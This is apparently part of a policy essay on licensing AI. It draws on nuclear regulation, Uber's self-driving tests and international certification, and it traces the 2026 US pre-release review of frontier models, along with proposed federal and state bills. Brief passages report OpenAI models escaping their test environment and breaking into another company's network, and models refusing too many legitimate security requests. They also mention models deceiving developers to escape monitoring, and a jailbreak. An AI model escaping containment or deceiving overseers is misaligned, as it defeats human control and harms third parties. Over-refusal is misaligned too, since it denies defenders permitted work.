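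Competition in one industry can therefore weaken licensing in another. A reactor company cannot skip the NRC's review, just as a drug company cannot skip its trials, but the AI companies and the government are in a hurry, and they can press for faster reviews for all applicants.

The main case against this is *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Guerra and Khlaaf accuse the government of using a supposed AI arms race to abandon safety thresholds that survived the Cold War. They also object to using generative AI to prepare licensing documents, which they think oversimplifies the work of showing that a plant is safe.

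In *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, the AI Now Institute adds that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years and can't safely match the pace of AI. This is a strong argument against rushing reviews, because cutting 18 months from the review of a plant that takes twelve years saves an eighth of the time, and the electricity will still arrive too late for the models that companies are training now. It is a weaker argument against building reactors at all, since a plant that runs for 60 years can replace fossil fuels whatever happens to AI.

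*Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* also objects that the NRC must consult the Energy and Defense departments on radiation limits. The institute's claim that they lack relevant experience is less convincing, because the Energy Department has set dose limits for its own workers for decades. The department's interest in getting reactors built is a better reason for concern.

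Supporters reply that a quick review can be careful. Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's main lobby, argues that efficiency keeps reviewers' attention on the risks that matter most. Nieh says that the NRC is not rushing and that its staff had discussed many of the changes for years. Both may be right about the three permits so far. Finding out will take years of construction and operation, and serious accidents are so rare that a modest rise in risk could go unnoticed for decades.

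### What independence consists of

Moving a regulator out of a ministry is only one way to protect its judgement. Appointments, funding, mandate and expertise also matter, and an agency can be strong in one and weak in another.

| | AEC, 1954–74 | Japan's agency before 2012 | NRC in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Commissioners chosen by the president | Officials of the industry ministry | Commissioners with fixed terms, one of whom the president fired |
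| Funding | Congress | The ministry's budget | Mostly industry fees, with caps ordered |
| Mandate | Promote and license | Safety, inside a ministry that promoted | Safety, weighed with the benefits of nuclear power |
| Expertise | Strong, but leaders could overrule it | Weak, so it relied on operators | Strong, but many experts have left |

Appointment matters because officials who can lose their jobs over a decision will think about that when they make it. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and by law a president may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In June 2025 Trump fired one, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. ProPublica reports that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before, and that an administration lawyer told a meeting to assume the agency would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do". *How the NRC lost its independence*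 (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews all the NRC's draft rules.

This political control differs from the capture that Japan's commission described. The pressure comes from an elected president, so voters can change it. But the effect on a safety decision may be the same if the president wants what the industry wants. Nieh has defended the agency's autonomy, saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

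Funding from industry fees is less dangerous than it sounds if companies must pay no matter what the agency decides. It becomes a problem when the agency loses money by taking longer or refusing a license, which the caps could cause.

A nuclear regulator whose mandate covers only accidents will ignore the people harmed by coal plants that reactors could replace. It therefore makes sense for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to weigh a reactor's benefits, just as the FDA weighs a drug's. But if the NRC were also responsible for the industry's growth, with a target of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, it would fail by its own measure each time it refused a sound company with a doubtful design. Congress could leave that target to the Energy Department.

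A shortage of experts may be the NRC's most urgent problem. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). That is a net loss of about a sixth of its staff, at a time when it expects many more applications. In September the GAO, Congress's auditor, called on the NRC in *Nuclear Power* to assess its workforce needs better. Nieh is considering higher pay for technical staff. An agency short of experts has to rely on the applicant's experts, as Japan's regulator did and the FAA did with Boeing.

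An independent regulator should still be accountable, because it can be wrong for years and can be too cautious as easily as too lax. One safeguard is to require it to explain its decisions publicly. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, told a Senate hearing in May that the NRC had stopped publishing all its commissioners' votes on some matters. He said he trusted the agency's work but wanted to be able to verify it. After the AEC hid its experts' doubts about Fermi 1, Congress made such advice public, which let outsiders judge the regulator's decisions while leaving the regulator to make them.

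## Rivals beyond the licence's reach

A licence binds only people whom the authority can punish or keep out. A company that dislikes one country's rules can move its work to another, and a foreign competitor may never have needed the licence. Both problems also arise between American states, as they did with Uber's driverless cars.

### Uber leaves California

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a person in each car had to watch the road constantly. After a week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber put its cars on trucks to Arizona, which required no special permit. *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016) quotes Arizona's governor,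 Doug Ducey, welcoming them "with open arms and wide open roads".

The permit was no great burden. It cost $150, and 26 other companies had one by the following March, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017). SFBay's *Uber’s driverless cars leave California for Arizona* reports that the department had called the process simple and offered Uber a faster review. Uber gave in and got a permit within three months. The permit covered two cars and 48 backup drivers, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported, while the 16 cars stayed in Arizona.

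On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

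The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It also rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

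The move to Arizona explains only part of this. Nobody in the state government had asked Uber how it would keep a lone operator attentive, and the question might have exposed the problem. But California's permit might not have saved Herzberg. It required trained operators who actively watched the road, as Uber's own rules did, but it did not require a second person in the car. Uber removed the second person months after leaving California, while it held a California permit.

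A more demanding licence would have had a better chance. After the crash, Pennsylvania asked companies that tested above 25 miles per hour to use two operators or one with extra training. The NTSB recommended that Arizona have experts review each company's plan for inattentive operators before testing began. It also noted that no comprehensive study had compared the states' rules by their safety results.

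### Four ways to reach further

Uber came back to California because it wanted to test there. A government can use the same kind of pressure on foreign companies, and it has three other ways to extend its reach:

| Remedy | How it works | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Foreign firms must meet the rules before they sell in the country | Firms that don't need that market |
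| Mutual recognition | Countries accept each other's certificates | A careless certifier abroad |
| International inspection | A shared body checks countries or sites | Countries that refuse inspectors |
| Control of a scarce input | Suppliers withhold something that developers need | Stockpiles, smuggling and substitutes |

The FDA relies on control over market access, which works well when the danger comes from the product being sold. It offers less protection against a laboratory accident abroad, which can harm people in countries where the company has never sold anything.

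Computer chips are the obvious scarce input for AI, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still trained a strong model, using chips made to comply with an earlier version of the restrictions. The training reportedly cost $6 million, though the full development costs were probably much higher. Export controls can slow a rival without stopping it, and they become less effective as developers learn to do more with each chip.

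### How one country comes to trust another's certificate

Civil aviation has combined the first three remedies for decades. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country that registers an aircraft certifies the aircraft and its crew. Other member countries must accept those certificates if the requirements behind them meet the minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that the convention created, sets those standards. An airline can therefore fly to dozens of countries without applying for a new airworthiness certificate in each.

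Accepting a foreign certificate is risky if the foreign regulator doesn't do its job. Since 1999 ICAO has audited governments to check whether each has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing and supervising airlines. It can't fine a country or ground its aircraft, so any penalty must come from other governments. The FAA, for example, assesses foreign regulators itself. It downgraded Mexico's regulator in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

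The system still lets one regulator's mistakes spread to others. Regulators around the world relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, and an audit of a country's procedures may not uncover a fault in one design.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adapts this arrangement to AI by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms. A government would pass and enforce rules that met international standards, and the organisation would check that it did. Countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

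If the international body certified governments, it would not need to inspect every developer or see its trade secrets, and each country could choose its own kind of regulation. The import ban would give a government a reason to join even if it cared little about safety. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) warns that without international rules, countries may compete by weakening their own, much as Arizona did to attract Uber.

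The ban would be harder to enforce than one in aviation. An uncertified airliner has to land at a foreign airport, where officials can see it and turn it away. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden AI model to design a pump, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public. The ban would also need support from a large enough group of importers. If the United States joined and China did not, many countries would be reluctant to give up trade with either.

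Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons, so they are not a substitute for licensing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the material, seal containers and review camera footage. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, as a significant quantity. Its inspectors do not license reactors or judge their safety. Japan was fully under safeguards and had diverted no material when the tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima.

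A similar inspection of AI data centres might verify how many chips a country had, or whether it had carried out a forbidden training run. That would help enforce a limit on computing power, but it would not show that a permitted model was safe.

### The argument from foreign competition

Many American politicians and companies oppose strict rules at home because they fear losing to China. They argue that a licence would slow the more responsible country and let an authoritarian rival get the most powerful technology first, which could be worse than the accidents the licence was meant to prevent. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

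Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more to national security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri counters the first by pointing to how quickly Chinese developers caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China.

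Those figures are now old, and users' votes are a poor measure of dangerous abilities. A lead of a few months could also grow if AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. The evidence is also awkward for supporters of licensing, because if rivals copy every advance within months, a licence at home can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for only that long.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, citing a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision and cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent, and the faster FDA reviews that followed the introduction of user fees. These examples show that a review can be quick, but not that regulation causes no delay. The British regulator selected the firms, so they may have been better than average, and the FDA's review times leave out the years of trials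 before a review.

How much a licence slows a country depends on when developers have to wait. Suppose the leading laboratory is six months ahead of a foreign rival and each review takes two months. If the licence covers only release, the laboratory can work on its next model during the review. Its customers get each model two months late, but its research lead need not shrink much unless lost sales cut its budget. If it has to stop work before training each new generation, it loses eight months over four generations and the rival overtakes it. Foreign competition is therefore a much stronger argument against a development licence than against a release licence.

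Abiri answers the third assumption by arguing that unregulated speed is itself dangerous, because it would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they can't control. This argument is persuasive about dangers that begin in a country's own laboratories, but it doesn't settle what a government should do if it believes a rival will build the same systems anyway.

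### What China requires

Chinese developers do face rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on training data and content. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing", one for the algorithm and one for the generative AI service.

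By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services in China, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they used a model already on file. Cui (2025) reports 64 filings at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025.

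Officials call this filing, but it works much like a licence because a company has to satisfy them before it launches a covered service. Abiri cites a report that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months in 2023. The process has since become faster, and the average filing in Beijing takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

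China also punishes services that break the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a recent campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products.

These controls are still a poor substitute for a safety licence. They grew out of China's system for controlling online speech, and much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot may say. They also apply only to services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without this approval. The filings show that Western companies aren't the only ones that wait for official approval, but they don't show that China would stop a laboratory from developing something catastrophic.

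### What the European Union requires

The EU uses access to its market to regulate foreign developers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

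These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law. But the regime is not a licensing system, because a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI might do so.

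Europe fell behind in AI years before the Act's duties for these models began, so those duties can't have caused the lag that opponents of regulation often blame on it. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who thinks Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy matter more than its digital rules. American companies also have to meet the EU's requirements when they sell there, so the burden doesn't fall only on European companies.

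### What a licence at home can still do

Open-weight models are the strongest limit on what one country can achieve alone. The best of them are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed models. A licence at home can therefore give people a few months to repair software or prepare vaccines, but it can't stop a dangerous ability from becoming available.

| Hazard | Effect of a licence in one country |
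|---|---|
| Faulty products used in that country | Reduces it, if foreign sellers need the licence too |
| Accidents at its own laboratories | Reduces it, if the licence covers development |
| Misuse of abilities that foreign models will soon have | Delays it by roughly the length of their lag |
| A disaster that begins in a foreign laboratory | Does not prevent it, and may make it more likely |

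An unregulated rival can cancel a licence's safety gains by becoming more reckless. Suppose three laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, for a total risk of about 27 percent. A licence that halves the risk at two of them lowers the total to about 19 percent, even though the third is abroad and unregulated. But the third may see a chance to win and become more reckless, and the gain disappears if its risk rises from 10 to about 19 percent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the leader can likewise be worse than none.

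Rules against theft mostly avoid the conflict between protecting the public and staying ahead of foreign rivals. A licence that makes a company guard its model weights protects the public from anyone who might steal them. It also stops a foreign rival from getting for free what the company spent billions to develop, so even a government that cares mainly about winning has a reason to require it.

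## Frontier AI in the United States in 2026: review before release without a licensing statute

No US law requires developers to get a licence for a frontier model. Even so, in June 2026 the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own. Ten days before the first of these steps, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licence.

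### From Mythos to a secret framework

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. The company kept it from the public and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

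Anthropic chose that delay itself. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, offered developers a way to involve the government. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a review that works like this:

1. Security agencies write a classified set of tests for hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects government secrets, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
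3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before passing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the partners may get it well before the public does. The order does not limit how long the partners can have exclusive access.

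Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* advised clients the same day that the government had no veto and that developers still controlled when they released a model.

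On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to a letter of 3 August from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), the order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The senators write that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

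| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a set group of trusted partners |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for a small group only |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
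| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 3 August | A White House official confirms that the review framework is final |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had limited the launch "at the request of the US government". OpenAI also gave the government the names of the partners who received the model.

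The administration finished the framework on schedule. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. In October, two Democratic senators were still asking about the industry's influence on the unreleased document (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

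### Whether this is a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that review before release amounts to licensing. He says no single step created this system, but the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner notes that experts across the political spectrum have used the same description.

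People with very different politics can agree on this description because it doesn't depend on whether review is a good idea. Supporters of free markets dislike the delay and the government's control over a private product. Conner wants stronger rules for AI but objects to one president holding this power without Congress or the courts. The five senators criticise the administration mainly for making American companies less competitive, a complaint more often made against regulation.

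The administration describes its policy as cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. On this account, the government needs early access to a model that could break into government computers, and companies benefit from helping it prepare.

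The administration has a good legal argument about OpenAI, because the company could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. If waiting 12 days would cost a developer $100 million and a sudden shutdown would cost it $1 billion, the developer does better to wait when it sees more than a 10 percent chance that launching against the government's wishes would lead to a shutdown. A request backed by that threat can delay a launch as effectively as a licensing requirement.

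Anthropic's case was closer to the withdrawal of a licence, because the Commerce Department used legal force. But the company had never needed permission, and it had no published conditions for getting its models back.

### The parts of the review

An ordinary licensing law specifies in advance who decides, on what evidence and by when. The order specifies some of this for its voluntary review, but the June restrictions largely fell outside it.

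| Part | Voluntary review under the order | Restrictions in June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order that puts no duty on developers | Export controls for Anthropic, a request to OpenAI |
| Criteria | Classified tests of hacking ability | An undisclosed security concern for Anthropic |
| Evidence | The government's own tests, using the developer's model | Not public |
| Decision-maker | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | The Commerce Department for Anthropic, unnamed officials for OpenAI |
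| Time limit | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model | None announced |
| Appeal | None in the order | Private negotiation |

Conner calls the June controls a stark contradiction of the order. They went against its spirit, but probably not its wording. The clause about licences limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. It does not take away the export powers Congress has given the Commerce Department.

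Export controls are nevertheless an odd tool for this purpose. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and American law can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans, even if the model was just as dangerous when they used it. The government could therefore lose much of this power if companies improved their identity checks.

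The order's criteria are also narrow. They would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The NSA's threshold only determines which models qualify for review. The published order has no standard for deciding which of those models are safe to release, although the secret framework may contain one.

The senators say the concern about Anthropic's models was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. They ask how officials will tell apart an isolated jailbreak, a fault the developer can repair, and an ability too dangerous to release. The distinction matters because a company can often fix a jailbreak in days, but may have to retrain or withdraw a model whose basic abilities are the problem.

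The government tests covered models itself, so developers don't have to supply the proof as drug companies do. This makes review cheaper for developers and harder for them to manipulate. But the government's testers have little time to learn how a new model behaves, and outsiders can't check their work. The senators want to know whether independent experts can take part.

It is also hard to tell who is in charge. The senators addressed their letter to six people, including the White House chief of staff and the secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury. They asked which officials make the decisions and what part each agency plays. Outsiders cannot hold an official responsible for a mistake if they don't know who made the decision.

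A company that loses has little recourse, whereas steamboat engineers had a right of appeal in 1852. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The 2018 law behind most of the Commerce Department's export controls also exempts those controls from the usual court review of agency decisions, though a company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution.

Companies at the White House meeting presumably know more about the framework than the public does. Conner's list of open questions includes who has access to the framework, which models it covers, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If established developers have seen the rules and a new competitor hasn't, the competitor can't prepare for them.

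### What Congress might put in its place

The senators and Conner both want Congress to write the rules. Conner would let the government restrict a model temporarily, but only if it disclosed the restriction and the company could challenge it in court. Congress could also overrule the restriction.

Members of Congress have proposed several systems. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws in California and New York. The draft would cover only frontier developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk is wider in one way, because the deaths or damage would not have to come from a single incident. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious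 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so it would not count ten separate attacks that each killed ten people with a model's help, even though 100 people died in total.

The draft also includes some safety incidents in which nobody was harmed, which could help officials learn from near misses, as happens in aviation. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, though these may be among the most useful warnings.

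In July the two representatives turned the core of this draft into a U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Developers would have to disclose information, undergo independent audits and report incidents, but would not need permission for each release. The bill would override state law on three specific functions, not on AI development as a whole.

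Private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the checking, much like the private certifiers in Ball's plan. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that Congress's auditor would report every year on whether these bodies were independent of the AI industry. Obligations would be tiered, and a developer in a higher tier would also have to meet the requirements of the lower ones.

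The FRONTIER Act's fines reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that broke one rule for 12 days would owe at most $12 million. In the earlier example, launching 12 days sooner was worth $100 million. A developer in a race might therefore accept the fine and launch anyway. The bill's stronger measure is an emergency power that lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

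Such orders work only if a developer can carry them out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The ability to slow or restrict a system could matter as much as the ability to stop it. In June, Anthropic had no precise way to obey a Commerce Department order about foreigners, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown.

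In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable precautions and can be held liable if it doesn't. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer oppose that last step. On 19 November they released an outline of their SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and outsiders would check their work. The government could fine developers and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor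 – not a ceiling", because states could pass stronger rules.

On 3 December Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service). It comes closest to a true licence because it would require approval before release, as Transformer reported the next day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Such monitors would resemble the inspectors the NRC stations at nuclear plants, and they could see dangers that arise long before a company asks to release anything.

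| Measure | What the developer must do | Must it wait for permission? | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, though it may offer early access | Not officially | None in the order itself | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Disclose, undergo audits, report incidents | No | Emergency orders from the commerce secretary | House bill |
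| SAFE AI Act | Adopt a safety framework, report incidents, accept outside checks | None announced | Emergency orders for serious and immediate danger | Outline |
| MONITOR Act | Get its model approved | Yes | Refusal of approval | Senate bill |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | No | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |

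The state laws rely on disclosure. In California a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has a similar framework. These laws may reveal that a company has broken its own safety rules, but none would have let a state hold back Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

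None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not become law by then.

### What the developers propose

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written proposals for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It found that important duties in the blueprint depend on things that don't exist yet, including certified assessors and ways to measure whether a model is improving itself or escaping human control.

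The institute's main worry is that Congress could override state AI laws before a federal system is ready to replace them. The override could take a day, but building the tests and training the assessors would take years, and developers might have no effective rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system is ready. Companies would have more paperwork for a while, but they would have a reason to help build the federal system quickly.

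The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, did more to address the lack of tests. It would have set up a federal testing programme, partly to give Congress evidence for later rules.

Anthropic's leaked draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened a catastrophe above a set size. In effect, only the Commerce Department could do this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Having a single decision-maker would answer one of the senators' questions. The draft would also set a defined limit on the power that the department used against Anthropic in June, which may help explain the company's interest. A high threshold is good for predictability, but it could leave the government unable to act on a model that threatened serious harm just below it.

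### Does review favour large firms and slow down defenders?

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is among the critics who argue that review helps large firms and slows defensive uses of AI.

The first objection applies more strongly to the secret framework than to review in general. A large developer can hire former officials, employ staff with security clearances and attend meetings at the White House. A start-up may not know that its model is covered until the government contacts it. But a test of hacking ability would exempt most small developers, whatever they spent on training, and the government pays for the tests. So far the restrictions have affected two of the largest developers, which may have helped their smaller rivals.

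The restrictions also fell on one company at a time. While Anthropic's models were offline, its competitors could keep selling theirs. This is a little like a minimum safety standard that binds only one competitor, which can reward a less careful rival. If the framework applies the same standard to every developer, it should distort competition less than the June restrictions did. But a developer can decline to take part, and outsiders cannot check whether the standard is the same.

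The objection about defence depends on who gets early access and what attackers already have. Suppose a new model finds a software flaw that takes 20 days to repair, and partners get the model 30 days before everyone else. The table gives the longest time attackers could exploit the flaw.

| Who is defending | Attackers must wait for the public release | Attackers already have a similar model |
|---|---|---|
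| A trusted partner | 0 days | 20 days |
| A company that is not a partner | 20 days | 50 days |

If everyone got the model at once, both companies would be exposed for 20 days. So when attackers have no comparable model, early access protects partners without harming outsiders. If attackers already have one, perhaps a foreign model, delaying wider release helps nobody and leaves outsiders exposed for 30 days longer.

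The government can reduce this harm by sharing what the partners find. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse meant to check software flaws and distribute patches, so a company without access to the model might still get them. Epoch AI's review of Mythos also supports a short delay, because it found a clearer gain in exploiting flaws than in finding them. But that result applies to one model, and the next could differ.

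The five senators give an example of defenders being held back. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests. This is good evidence that badly designed safeguards can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence against government review, since the models' own restrictions caused the refusals. The senators suggest that developers may be making their models too cautious because they can't predict what the government will object to.

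They also report that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. Investors may have expected customers to leave American suppliers, but the rise does not show that many did.

Conner's most serious objection is that an administration that chose partners in secret could abuse its power by giving its own party a new model before an election, or by delaying a company that had criticised the president. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department when the export controls arrived. Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. But without published reasons, Anthropic's rivals and customers can't tell whether the controls were a security decision or a punishment.

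### Fast but unpredictable

The government acted quickly compared with other licensing authorities. It lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days and cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch about 12 days after its limited launch. The FDA and the NRC usually need many months, but the comparison is rough because they judge new applications with far more paperwork. Still, June's events weaken the claim that any government review must take longer than the useful life of an AI model.

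The process was fast but unpredictable. Suppose that one system always takes 30 days, while another clears 90% of models immediately and holds the rest for 90 days. The second has an average delay of only 9 days, but a hospital that could manage without its AI supplier for at most 45 days would need a backup only under the second system. The developer would also have trouble promising its customers a launch date under that system.

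Withdrawing a model causes more disruption than delaying it. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 can keep using its predecessor. Officials moved fast on Fable 5, but the controls still came three days after its launch, and customers who had already built the model into their work lost it within hours. A review before release is valuable partly because it can find a problem before people depend on the product.

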